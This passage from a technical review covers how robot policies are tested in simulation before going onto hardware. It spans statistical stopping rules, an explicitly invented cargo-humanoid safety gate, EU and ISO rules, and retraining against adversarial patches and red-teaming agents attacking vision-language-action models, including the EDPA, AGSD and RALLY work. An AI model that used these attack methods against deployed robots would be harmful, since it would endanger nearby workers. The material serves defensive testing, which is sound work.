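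In tests that included a Unitree G1 following movement commands, the intervals were on average about 52% narrower than those of the other methods with valid guarantees, excluding SureSim. With ten real trials or fewer, they were only about 10% narrower, so a developer who can run very few hardware trials is unlikely to gain much from this method.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

Real trials are expensive, so testers want to stop as soon as the result is clear. With an ordinary statistical test, checking after every trial and stopping at the first good result makes a false conclusion more likely. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use betting to avoid this problem when comparing two policies. Their test keeps a running total X, which starts at 1:

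new X = old X × [1 + ξ × (score of new policy − score of old policy)]

The stake ξ lies between 0 and 1, and the program sets it before each pair of trials. If the new policy is no better than the old one, X has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester checks it. The tester can therefore stop when X reaches 20 and conclude that the new policy is better. For example, if the stake stays at 0.5 and the new policy always scores 1 while the old one scores 0.5, X grows by a quarter with each pair of trials and passes 20 after 14 pairs.

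Snyder and colleagues applied the test to results from an earlier study that had used a fixed number of runs. With partial credit, the test needed 598 simulated runs instead of 2,000 (70% fewer) and 286 hardware runs instead of 500 (about 43% fewer). With only success or failure recorded, it needed 1,488 simulated runs and 388 hardware runs. An older betting method did about as well with partial credit, needing 604 simulated runs and 260 hardware runs, so most of the reduction comes from stopping early and giving partial credit rather than from the new formula.

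In a gate, this kind of test can check whether the new policy has lost abilities the old one had. The tester adds the largest acceptable loss, say 0.03, to each of the new policy's scores and tests whether the total beats the old policy's score. If X reaches 20, the tester can rule out a loss larger than that. When both policies succeed about 95% of the time, this would take roughly 600 runs of each, which is practical in simulation but not on hardware. The runs still have to be independent, and partial credit shouldn't count towards a safety limit, because a robot that hits a handler has failed even if it had completed most of its push.

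### A gate for a cargo robot

The following example shows how the parts fit together. **The robot, limits and results are all invented.** A humanoid pushes containers at up to 1 metre per second while one handler works nearby. Its developers have two simulators, A and B, with different renderers and physics engines. A critical event occurs when the robot, while moving, comes within half a metre of the handler.

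| Part of the gate | Invented requirement | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Day and night, dry and wet, in the proportions found in a year of site records | The sample has no snow or fog, so the robot may not work in them |
| Threats | A printed pattern up to 30 cm wide on a container or wall; the attacker knows the model | Infrared and lidar attacks not tested |
| Attack effort | 4 methods, 20 positions, 5 fresh starts each, 8,000 rounds per search | All 400 searches finished |
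| Critical events, random runs | None in 3,000 runs in either simulator (under 0.1%) | A: 0; B: 6 |
| Critical events, attacks | None in 100 rollouts at each position | None |
| Collisions with equipment | 95% upper bound under 1% | A: 12 in 3,000 (0.65%); B: 15 in 3,000 (0.77%) |
| Needless stops | 95% upper bound under 10% | A: about 8%; B: about 9% |
| Attack kept out of training | No critical events; at least 80% success | None; 84% success |
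| Lost abilities | At most 3 points worse on ten ordinary tasks | Larger loss ruled out on all ten |
| Physical spot check | 60 random pairs with the lower end of the interval at 0.80 or above; 30 chosen cases without a critical event | Waiting for the simulated tests |

The policy passed everything in simulator A but had six critical events in simulator B, all on wet nights when the ground beside the handler reflected a lamp. Simulator B had 150 such runs, so the failure rate in those conditions was 4%. Combining the results from both simulators would give 6 in 6,000, or 0.1%, which makes the problem look borderline.

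Research on self-driving cars supports using two simulators, but mostly to identify failures that are specific to one of them. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) recommends repeating failures in a second simulator for this purpose. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) found that two simulators together predicted the failures of a small car's digital twin better than either did alone, though the twin is itself a simulation. *SimFusion* (2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in a less detailed and a more detailed simulator, recorded where the two disagreed, and used the more detailed one to confirm failures. Discarding failures that appear in only one simulator can save engineers from chasing simulator errors, but at a safety gate it could also discard the only warning of a real danger. The gate should therefore treat a critical event in either simulator as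 a failure until someone explains it.

When the developers rerun the six cases with A's physics and B's images, five of the six critical events recur, so B's images alone are enough to cause most of them. To find out whether the real camera has the same problem, they wet the floor of a test hall, put a lamp behind a dummy and run the real robot 20 times. The robot keeps its distance from the dummy every time.

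The 20 clean trials don't justify blaming simulator B and continuing. If the real failure rate in these conditions were 4%, as in B, the robot would still have a 44% chance of completing all 20 without a failure. At that rate, the developers would need 74 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. They exclude wet nights from the operating conditions instead, so the operator has to stop the robot when it rains after dark.

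They can't delete the wet-night runs from the old results and count the rest as clean, because they chose the exclusion after seeing where the failures were. They draw 3,000 new runs in each simulator under the narrower conditions, and neither simulator produces a critical event.

The robot can now go through the spot check. In the 60 random pairs, the average score is 0.92 in simulator A and 0.85 on the robot, so the correction is −0.07. Applying this lowers simulator A's overall average from 0.93 to 0.86, with an interval from 0.81 to 0.91, which meets the requirement. The 30 chosen cases are ten patterns that lowered success in simulation, ten that had no effect there and ten near misses. None causes a critical event on the robot.

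Ten hardware trials without a failure, using patterns that were harmless in simulation, support only the conclusion that fewer than 26% of simulated passes would fail on hardware. At least one trial would almost certainly have failed if the simulator were as unreliable as the one in the test by Sohail and colleagues, where 47% of simulated passes were real failures, but ten trials are too few to show that the simulator is reliable.

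The policy passes, which justifies supervised trials on the apron with the speed limit and an emergency stop still in place. The pass does not make it ready for unsupervised work, because the simulated runs can't rule out a critical event rate just below 0.1% of pushes. At 40 pushes a day, that would be about one every 25 days.

### The three documents VicOne recommends

VicOne advises operators to request three documents before letting a robot work alongside people. All three would be useful, but VicOne doesn't set a pass mark for any of them.

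One of the things VicOne asks for is a report on adversarial input tests, covering visual, spatial and voice attacks on the deployed version of the model. Naming the version matters because tests of an older policy give little evidence about the current one. But the tests could find no successful attacks because the search was weak, and VicOne doesn't ask how much effort went into the attacks or for a comparison with random patterns. The report would also focus on the model's perception, so it might not show how the robot moved.

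Another document, an assessment of simulation validation and "transfer integrity", should list the behaviours that the developers tested, the failures they found and those that remained before transfer. An operator could use the remaining failures to set limits on where and when the robot works. However, the list can't include failures that the simulator missed, and VicOne's description doesn't mention any paired trials on hardware. Without such trials, the document wouldn't show whether the results hold after transfer. The assessment also goes out of date when the developers switch to a new type of policy.

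VicOne also recommends testing the robot's own set of sensors against spoofing, in conditions that "approximate the target environment". That wording would allow a test entirely in simulation, even for infrared attacks, which simulated depth cameras typically don't model. A test with real sensors would be stronger, but it would also need to record how the robot moves.

These documents might not give a failure rate under ordinary conditions or show whether adversarial training had damaged other abilities. An operator can ask for the missing information as a condition of purchase, whatever the law requires. The most useful additions would be the number of runs and failures at each level of harm, the settings of every attack search, the paired real trials, and the number of earlier versions that failed the same gate.

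## Do standards and laws require such a test?

Neither the European Union's machinery law nor its AI Act requires a developer to test a policy against misleading inputs in a simulator before transfer. Both require certain results but largely let the manufacturer choose the tests. They also apply at a later stage than the gate would. The machinery law applies when a company sells a robot or first uses it for its intended purpose, which normally doesn't include copying a policy to a test robot in a closed hall. EU law does not govern the trial at Haneda, but it would apply to the same humanoid at an airport in Europe.

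### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027; until then, the directive governs new robots. The Regulation covers most powered machines with moving parts, including a robot that lacks only the software for its intended job. A humanoid sold without its container-pushing policy can therefore count as machinery. The exclusions include most motor vehicles, military machines and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories.

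One provision, headed "Protection against corruption", requires the manufacturer to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. The robot must also be able to identify its installed safety software at any time and collect evidence of changes to it. This helps an operator confirm that the policy on the robot is the one the developers tested. It offers little protection against a printed patch, which doesn't alter the software.

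The requirements for control systems are more relevant. These systems must withstand external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. A patch on a container is an external influence, and after the published attacks on real robot arms, a manufacturer would struggle to call it unforeseeable. But the duty applies "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", so the manufacturer could reply that nobody is likely to attach a patch in a restricted area. The Regulation does not mention adversarial patches, so both readings are arguable until an authority or court rules.

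Even if patches are covered, the manufacturer does not have to search for them. The Regulation requires manufacturers to remove hazards where possible, then protect people from the remaining risks, then warn users about any that are left. A robot behind a fence might therefore comply no matter how badly it misreads a patch. The Regulation also allows for objectives that the state of the art may not be able to meet, but the design must come as close to them as possible.

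### When an outside body has to assess the robot

Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but an outside body, called a notified body, must assess systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. In one of the three permitted procedures, the notified body examines the design documents and a specimen of the robot, so simulation results alone would not be enough. The Regulation does not require the body to test the robot's camera with an adversarial patch.

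The Regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear which policies this rule covers. A policy that keeps learning while in use easily fits the term. If a policy's weights are fixed before sale, a manufacturer can argue that its behaviour no longer evolves, but an authority can reply that the behaviour still came from machine learning.

Whether the rule applies also depends on what the policy does. A policy that detects handlers and stops the robot performs a safety function. If a separate laser scanner with conventional software stops the robot instead, the manufacturer can say that the policy only pushes containers. Using a separate scanner is often good engineering, since it still works when a patch misleads the cameras. But it could leave the robot's most complicated program without any outside assessment, and an attacker may be able to deceive the scanner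 too.

Where sensor data controls safety-related operations, the Regulation requires the manufacturer's technical file to describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations and the processes used for "data, development, testing and validation". A developer could report simulated attacks there, but the Regulation sets no minimum number of runs and no limit on the simulator's error. The file is meant for the authorities, not the operator.

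### The AI Act's duty on adversarial examples

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, technical measures must address attacks including adversarial examples and the poisoning of training data, which can plant a hidden trigger. The article does not prescribe a simulator, a search method or a pass mark.

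For most working robots, though, Article 15 will not apply directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved machinery to a list of products that are exempt from most of the Act's high-risk duties. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery law, including ones that reflect Article 15, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties for other products. The dates now depend on the kind of robot:

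| Robot | Duty concerning attacks | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo humanoid | Control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts | 20 January 2027 |
| Cargo humanoid with high-risk AI | New machinery requirements reflecting Article 15 | 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Surgical robot sold as a medical device, with high-risk AI | Article 15 itself | 2 August 2028 |
| Security robot that identifies people at a distance by their faces | Article 15, for the identification system | 2 December 2027 |

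Whether a container-pushing policy counts as high-risk depends partly on whether it is a "safety component". The amended definition covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks, and components whose failure endangers people or property. A policy that could drive a 1.5-tonne container into a handler seems to fit the second half of the definition, however its developer describes it. A developer might still rely on the amendment's introduction, which says that systems intended only for automation or convenience do not perform a safety function.

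### The ISO robot standards

Standards from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The EU can also give a standard legal effect by listing it in its Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. In January 2025, CEN, the European standards body, approved the European version of its first part, *EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), to replace the 2011 edition. The standard only partly fits a walking humanoid. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO noted that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. An ISO 10218 certificate does not prove that anyone tested attacks on the robot's cameras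 or checked its simulator, which only the test reports can show.

Balancing robots need their own rules partly because they can fall over when they lose power. Cutting power is a standard way to make a fixed robot arm safe, but it might make a humanoid collapse onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that balance on legs or wheels in workplaces where the public has little or no access, such as an airport apron. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft under consultation, so nobody can yet certify a robot to a final version. According to ISO's abstract, the standard will deal with all significant hazards in intended use and foreseeable misuse. The abstract does not mention adversarial inputs to perception or evidence from simulation, though the full requirements may. A planned second part will cover how companies fit such robots into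 particular applications. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, says that drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. If the group keeps to it, the standard will arrive at about the same time as the EU's new AI requirements for machinery.

### What carmakers must show about a simulator

The rules for road vehicles address when an assessor may trust a simulator's results, a question the machinery law leaves open. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026).

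The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, so it does not apply to a humanoid. It binds manufacturers only through the countries that apply it. The forum also prepared a parallel global technical regulation, which countries can adopt into their own law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, had already set binding EU criteria for judging virtual test results. The UN's rules on driver assistance also have an annex on judging these results.

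Other documents are only advisory. The UN's draft guidance on automated driving explains how to judge a simulator but does so "without introducing new obligations", according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, offers technical guidance on the EU criteria.

A credibility assessment normally combines verification and validation. Verification tests whether the software calculates what its designers intended, for instance whether a smaller time step gives nearly the same braking distance. Validation compares the results with real-world measurements. A simulator can pass verification but fail validation if, for example, it correctly solves equations that leave out rain.

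rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* lists what the draft global regulation asks manufacturers to document. rFpro sells simulation software and so has an interest in presenting these rules as important, but its list is specific. The right-hand column below shows what each item might look like for a cargo robot. **All the robot examples are invented.**

| Evidence about the simulator | Example for a cargo robot |
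|---|---|
| Scope | Dry daytime pushes at up to 1 metre per second, with printed patterns up to 30 cm wide |
| Limitations | No scattering of laser light in rain; no infrared interference |
| Assumptions | Handlers walk at a steady speed and do not step backwards |
| Sources of uncertainty | Floor friction, measured at only 12 points; the colours of printed ink |
| Numerical error | Closest distance to a dummy within 6 cm of the real value in 57 of 60 paired trials |
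| Explained discrepancies | In the other three trials the robot turned late because of a camera delay that the simulator lacked |

An entry like the last one should lead the developers to add the delay to the simulator and repeat the affected tests. The scope is equally important because it stops a manufacturer from using a simulator validated for braking as evidence about patches. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal under which assessors would be expected to keep their own virtual tests within the simulator's capabilities.

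Assessors may also change the starting conditions or environment in the manufacturer's scenarios, including at the edge of the declared operating conditions, according to another draft on GlobalAutoRegs. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a simulator to match reality in only a few chosen cases. For a robot, an assessor might move a patch from the container door to the wall and ask for a new simulated run and a matching physical one.

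Even these rules do not set the kind of gate described earlier. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the forum's co-chair for automated driving told members that the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a car simulator missed failures as often as the one in the rover test by Sohail and colleagues, the manufacturer would have to explain the discrepancies, and the assessor would judge whether the explanation was good enough.

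Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the public description of ISO 25785-1 contains an equivalent for robots. The closest legal duty is to describe testing and validation in the technical file, but that description need not include an error estimate. Robot developers could adopt the carmakers' format voluntarily, and much of the content would come from the paired trials they would need for a good gate.

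### When retraining calls for a new assessment

A developer who retrains a deployed policy may have to assess the robot again. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, this depends on whether the change is a "substantial modification". The change can be physical or digital, and it has to meet all of these conditions:

- It happens after the robot's sale or first use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
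- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- That risk calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the robot stable or strong enough.

The last condition excludes many software changes, as these invented cases show:

| Retraining | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer retrains on new patches under an update plan in its original risk assessment | No, because it planned the change |
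| An airport's contractor retrains the policy, which then overlooks handlers in dull vests; the robot needs another scanner wired into its safety stop | Yes |
| The same fault appears, but the airport can control the risk by keeping handlers out of the area | Probably not, because the robot needs no new device |
| The contractor trains the robot to push heavier containers, and it needs new protection against toppling | Yes, if the manufacturer had not planned for such loads |

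A company that makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. It must carry out the required assessment and declare on its own responsibility that the robot complies. The threshold is lower for an importer or distributor, which becomes the manufacturer if it modifies a robot in a way that might affect compliance. The same retraining could therefore make a dealer, but not the airport that bought the robot, legally responsible as a manufacturer.

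Even when an update is planned, the manufacturer must report changes that may affect compliance and get them approved if a notified body has certified the design. The robot's control system must also make it possible to keep a log of uploaded safety software versions for five years, so an authority can find out which version was running at the time of an accident.

The AI Act uses a broader test for the high-risk systems it covers directly. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. Unplanned retraining that made a surgical robot's vision easier to mislead could meet this test even if the robot needed no new guard. The EU's 2026 amendment lists the parts of the Act that the Commission must carry over into the machinery law, and this definition is not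 among them. Unless lawmakers change that, a retrained cargo robot could become much more vulnerable to adversarial patches without legally needing a new assessment.

Most high-risk systems already on the market before the Act's duties begin are also exempt until their design changes significantly, and so are new units of the same model. The amendment's explanation of this rule does not specify whether new weights in an unchanged network count as a change of design. A provider who plans to retrain after August 2028 would be unwise to assume that the exemption will still apply.

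## Does retraining on the failures found fix them?

Retraining usually reduces the failures that developers retrain on. It is less certain to reduce similar failures that they haven't tested, and it can't target failures that the simulator missed. A simulated failure may also not be worth correcting if it comes from a flaw in the renderer, because the real robot will never have that problem.

### Ways to correct a policy before transfer

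Suppose a container-pushing robot drifts towards the handler when low sun shines on the container. The simplest correction is to add low-sun scenes to the training data. A policy that learns from demonstrations needs recordings of the correct movements in those scenes, while one that learns by reinforcement can practise in them. Developers who know less about the fault can widen domain randomisation, so that the simulator draws the sun's height, brightness and colour from a larger range, and hope that the policy learns to tolerate the variation.

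Adversarial training looks for the worst conditions while the policy is still learning. Its objective is

min_w E[ max_φ L(f_w(T(x; φ)), y) ], for φ in Φ

Here x is a camera image, y is the correct action and f_w is the policy with weights w. T applies a change φ, such as a patch or a coloured light, to the image. Φ is the set of permitted changes, and L measures the error in the resulting action. The inner maximum finds the change that causes the largest error under the current policy, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The new weights usually have a different worst case, so the training alternates between the two steps.

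Domain randomisation trains a policy on the average loss over randomly drawn settings instead of the maximum loss. If the policy misreads only one lighting setting in 1,000, that setting appears in about one of every 1,000 randomly drawn images. A successful adversarial search would keep returning to it until the policy handled it or did worse under another setting.

*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) credits adversarial training to Goodfellow and colleagues, and describes an early attempt to use it to make image recognition more reliable from unusual camera angles. The training helped much less with new objects than with those the system had already seen. Later work on robots has the same problem.

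If the policy is program code, an engineer or an AI model can rewrite the faulty lines instead of retraining. But if the code calls neural networks to find objects in the camera images, rewriting it doesn't change those networks.

### Bending objects until the robot fails

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) found failures in simulation, retrained the policy, and tested it on a real arm. To find failures, their program changes an object's shape by holding some points on its surface still, moving others, and bending the surface smoothly between them. It tries a batch of altered shapes in the simulator, keeps those on which the robot does worst, and moves a few of their points at random to make the next batch. The search needs no access to the policy's internals.

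Across 22 household objects, the shapes the search found lowered a grasping network's success rate by an average of 76% of its original value. When the researchers limited the search to small changes in shape, the reduction was still 58%. They also 3D-printed two of the altered objects and tested each 20 times with a real robot arm. The success rate fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver.

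They tested retraining on a different task, inserting a plug into a socket. They chose two altered plugs and retrained a separate copy of the policy on each, along with the normal plug. All the retraining took place in simulation. The real tests used 3D-printed plugs and 40 trials per shape:

| Policy retrained on | Plug in the test | Simulation, before → after | Real arm, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
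| Shape 1 | Shape 1 | 25% → 87.8% | 22.5% → 90% |
| Shape 1 | Normal | 96% → 87.5% | 90% → 85% |
| Shape 2 | Shape 2 | 45% → 93.8% | 55% → 82.5% |
| Shape 2 | Normal | 96% → 96% | 90% → 95% |

The simulator predicted both the damage and the recovery fairly well, and chance can't explain either recovery on the real arm. Goel and colleagues' claim that retraining preserved performance on the normal plug holds for the second copy, but the first lost 8.5 percentage points in simulation. Its loss on the real arm was two trials out of 40, which could be chance.

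The researchers tested each retrained policy only on the altered shape it had trained on. They had both printed plugs and both policies, but they don't report how the policy retrained on shape 1 did with shape 2. The results show that retraining can fix a particular failure and that the fix can carry over to hardware, but each policy may have learned to handle just one more plug. Running the shape search again on the retrained policy would be a better test because it would show whether new harmful shapes had become harder to find.

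This experiment also provides little evidence about cameras, because the policy on the real arm worked from the state of the parts and not from images. A second policy, which received a 3D scan of the plug at the start, improved from 31.3% to 81.3% on five altered shapes without losing performance on the normal one, but only in simulation.

### One agent attacks the code and another repairs it

In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026) automated the cycle of finding and fixing failures in policies written as code. Their method, RALLY, builds on systems such as ASPIRE, in which an AI model writes and debugs a robot program. RALLY adds a second AI agent that reads the program and its logs, looks for a weakness, and builds a scene to exploit it. If the program locates objects only at the start of a run, for example, the attacking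 agent can move one halfway through. The repairing agent then has up to two attempts to fix the program.

RALLY keeps a repair only if it raises the success rate on the new scene and doesn't lower it on any original scene or any scene from an earlier round. The second condition guards against a common problem with retraining, where fixing one fault brings back another. This check is reliable only if each scene is run enough times. If a repair makes the robot fail in one run out of ten on an old scene, 15 runs of that scene have a 21% chance of showing no failure.

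The attacking agent also receives a score for each scene:

score = (1 − s₀) × max(0, s₂ − s₀)

Here s₀ is the success rate on the scene before the repair, and s₂ is the rate two rounds later. If the robot always fails a scene at first and later completes it 80% of the time, the scene scores 0.8. Impossible scenes and scenes the robot could already handle both score 0, so the agent has a reason to avoid them.

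After eight rounds, the researchers froze each program and tested it on altered LIBERO scenes that neither agent had seen. The tests came from LIBERO-PRO, LIBERO-Plus and a third collection, LIBERO-MAX, in which some changes happen during the run:

| System that writes the program | Success before RALLY | Success after RALLY |
|---|---|---|
| ASPIRE | 60.7% | 80.6% |
| RHO | 47.6% | 62.6% |
| GaP | 47.0% | 60.7% |
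| RALLY's own | 65.5% | 83.2% |

The gains of 14 to 20 points are for new scenes but not always for new kinds of change. For example, the tests alter camera views and object positions, which the attacking agent could also alter. But practice with such changes doesn't by itself explain the gains. In a comparison on 12 tasks, average success rose by 14.8 points with the full method but fell by 0.3 points when the repairing agent used scenes drawn at random with the same tools. Scenes that the robot completed about half the time, similar to those that Kim's search concentrates on, didn't help either.

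When the attacking agent could see the logs but not the code, the gain shrank to 2.5 points. A developer who applies the same cycle to a VLA may also see a much smaller benefit, because nobody can read a VLA's weights the way the agent read the program, and only the logs are left.

Yoo and colleagues also tried the programs on a real Franka arm, after correcting them only in simulation. For the robustness trials, the task was always to put a can in a box:

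| Condition | Before RALLY | After RALLY |
|---|---|---|
| Original scene | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Can hidden from the scene camera | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Box moved during the run | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The program improved even on the original scene, which nobody had made harder, so the attacks in simulation apparently also prepared it for some of the ordinary differences between simulation and reality.

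A separate set of trials tested new tasks, such as putting a strawberry in the box or a cup in a bowl. The program succeeded in 74 of 80 trials (92.5%), compared with none before. The second agent had acted as a teacher here, proposing related tasks for practice, so the result is evidence that a program can learn to generalise across tasks, but it doesn't show that repairing failures under attack works.

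RALLY doesn't change the networks that locate objects, and Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that undetected errors in those networks can also mislead the attacking agent. If a patch on a container makes the detector miss a handler, rewriting the program won't fix the detector. The program could compare detections from two cameras and stop when they differ, but that helps only if the patch doesn't hide the handler in both.

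### Can developers afford adversarial training?

In their paper on transferable patches, Lu and colleagues call adversarial training of large VLAs "practically prohibitive". They say it needs massive amounts of interactive data and computing, and can make the policy substantially worse at its task. They don't test these claims, which they make only to explain why their attack imitates a hardened model instead of training one.

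Other results weaken all three objections. *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (2025) addresses the one about data. It describes using previously recorded data to train a policy against the worst-case noise in its actions, so the robot doesn't have to collect more data during training.

*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (SARF) retrains only the visual encoder, the part of a vision-language-action (VLA) model that turns images into internal numbers. It uses two copies of the encoder. One stays fixed and receives ordinary images, while the other is trained on disturbed ones. The training pushes the second copy to produce numbers similar to the first's, to direct the policy's attention to the same parts of the image, and to preserve the relationships between the regions that matter for the instruction.

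Retraining with SARF barely changed OpenVLA's average failure rate on ordinary LIBERO tasks, which went from 23.2% to 23.5%. Under AGSD, an attack that draws the policy's attention to the patch, the failure rate fell from 100% to 28.6%, even though the researchers had optimised the patch again on the retrained policy. In separate tests on one set of tasks, leaving out the attention part of the training raised the failure rate under attack from 17% to 87.5%. Leaving out the part that keeps the internal numbers similar more than doubled the failure rate on ordinary images.

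These results don't show that a developer could train a whole VLA on the full min-max objective with little compute. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* describes the exact inner maximum as computationally prohibitive for VLAs and replaces it with random draws. Training the small VLA SmolVLA this way took about 114 hours on one graphics processor, no longer than training without the disturbances. If every training step needed ten extra search steps of similar length, the same run would take about 52 days. Using several processors could shorten that, and a developer who only wants to correct an existing policy can retrain part of it instead.

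*Detect and Suppress* (2026) identifies an internal signal associated with patches and suppresses it only when a detector reports an attack. It does not retrain the model, so it relies on the detector to recognise each new patch.

### When the patch changes

A retrained policy may withstand the old patch only because that patch was optimised for the old weights. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an improvement survives a new attack. They first retrained the encoder to resist a patch attack called EDPA, using a simpler method than SARF. They then attacked the retrained policy, either with new EDPA patches optimised on it using the original number of search steps, or with a different attack, AGSD.

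The share of the improvement that survives is

share kept = (success after retraining, new patch − success before, new patch) / (success after retraining, old patch − success before, old patch)

| Policy and LIBERO tasks | Retraining | Before | After, old patch | After, new patch | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | EDPA | 22.2% | 96.2% | 85.4% (new EDPA patch) | 85% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | EDPA | 10% | 85.2% | 43.8% (new EDPA patch) | 45% |
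| OpenVLA, Goal | EDPA | 0% | 60.4% | 2.8% (AGSD) | 5% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | SARF | 0% | 74.6% | 73% (AGSD) | 98% |

More than half of the improvement on the Long tasks disappeared when the attacker repeated the search. The policy retrained on EDPA did almost as badly against a different attack as it had before retraining. The 60.4% may also be too high, because *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, by largely the same team, reports about 26% for what appears to be the same combination of policy, retraining and attack, though the two tests may have used different patches.

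SARF did well against both attacks, but AGSD was not a fully independent test. The same researchers designed SARF and AGSD together, and SARF corrects the policy's attention, which AGSD exploits. They list testing against other groups' attacks as future work. A patch that misleads the policy without diverting its attention would be a better test.

Testing only with weak attacks can wrongly suggest that patches no longer affect a retrained policy. The version of OpenVLA retrained on EDPA failed 96.6% of the time with an AGSD patch. With a patch of random colours, it failed an average of 27.2% of the time, hardly more than its 26.8% with no patch.

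Zhang and colleagues found that a repair can carry over to other tasks. They subtracted the encoder's original weights from its retrained weights and added the difference to a policy for tasks not used in the retraining. Adding the difference learned on the Spatial tasks raised success on the Goal tasks under EDPA patches from 22.2% to 87.2%. Averaging the differences from two sets of tasks gave a lower success rate, 76.6%, because the two pointed in nearly unrelated directions and partly cancelled out. Scaling the average back up to the typical size of a single difference raised success to 95.4%.

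The policy had therefore not just memorised the images of one task. However, the method requires encoders with the same design and starting weights, and it keeps the weaknesses of the original repair. For example, OpenVLA with differences learned from EDPA had only a 2% success rate on the Goal tasks under AGSD.

### What a policy can lose

Retraining against disturbances can teach a policy to ignore information it needs. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, researchers trained SmolVLA on images with widely varied colours to protect it from a coloured spotlight. This appeared to work in simulation, where the spotlight cut the original policy's success rate to 0% on three sets of tasks, while the retrained policy did about as well as under ordinary light.

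The researchers then removed all colour from the images. On the Spatial tasks, the original policy's success rate fell from 81.2% to 0%, while the retrained policy's stayed at about 80%. The retrained policy had stopped using colour, which the simulated tasks rarely required.

A real arm had to pick up whichever ball, red or blue, it was told to. Its success rate under normal light fell from 78.8% to 48.8%, about what it would achieve by picking a ball at random, and 90% of the failures involved the wrong colour. An airport robot with the same defect might avoid obstacles well but still push the wrong container.

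To solve this, the researchers kept the hue fixed and varied only saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. SmolVLA then succeeded 95% of the time under normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. The same change helped π0.5 much less. Even before retraining, π0.5 chose the wrong ball about half the time, which the researchers suspect comes from its original training.

Geometry can cause similar losses. In *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026), training with displaced wrist-camera views lowered success by 5.5 to 9.1 percentage points in three set-ups. The researchers qualify two of these comparisons, one of which also involved different training machines. The loss is still plausible, because a robot that learns not to rely on an object's position in the wrist-camera image loses the use of its closest view of the grip.

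Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that an accurate simulation can itself hinder learning in humanoids. They also cite earlier work in which excessive domain randomisation made policies overly cautious. They calculate that if a robot grows by a factor c in every dimension, the joint stiffness needed to hold it up grows as c⁴, while the strength of its motors grows only as c³. Doubling every dimension therefore halves the robot's motor strength relative to the stiffness it needs. The larger robot's random movements early in training soon reach its motors' limits, so it learns slowly.

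One approach lets the robot learn to walk in an easy, idealised simulator, then trains a second policy to reproduce those movements in a realistic one. The researchers used it on Apptronik's Apollo humanoid, but they give no measured comparison with ordinary training, and their argument concerns motors and joints, not cameras. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) makes a related criticism of VLA training, that developers typically introduce every kind of disturbance at once.

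### Surviving attacks and performing well

*Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) challenges the assumption that a policy which survives attacks will also do well in easier real conditions. Khor and Weng took 13 versions of a walking policy for the Unitree G1, saved at different points in two training runs, and ranked them by how well the real robot stepped in place. They compared this ranking with one from an ordinary simulation and one from a simulation in which a trained adversary pushed the robot's joints and limbs. Both simulated rankings had rank correlations below 0.25 with the real one, and the adversarial ranking was slightly worse.

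One study concludes that wider variation, closer matching of reality and adversarial disturbances don't guarantee good real-world performance. The evidence is limited because policy versions from late in the same training run may perform almost equally well, which makes any ranking of them unstable. In another test with five versions on uneven ground, the simulated ranking matched the real one perfectly under one performance measure but had a correlation of −0.3 with it under another. Another limitation is that the policies didn't use cameras.

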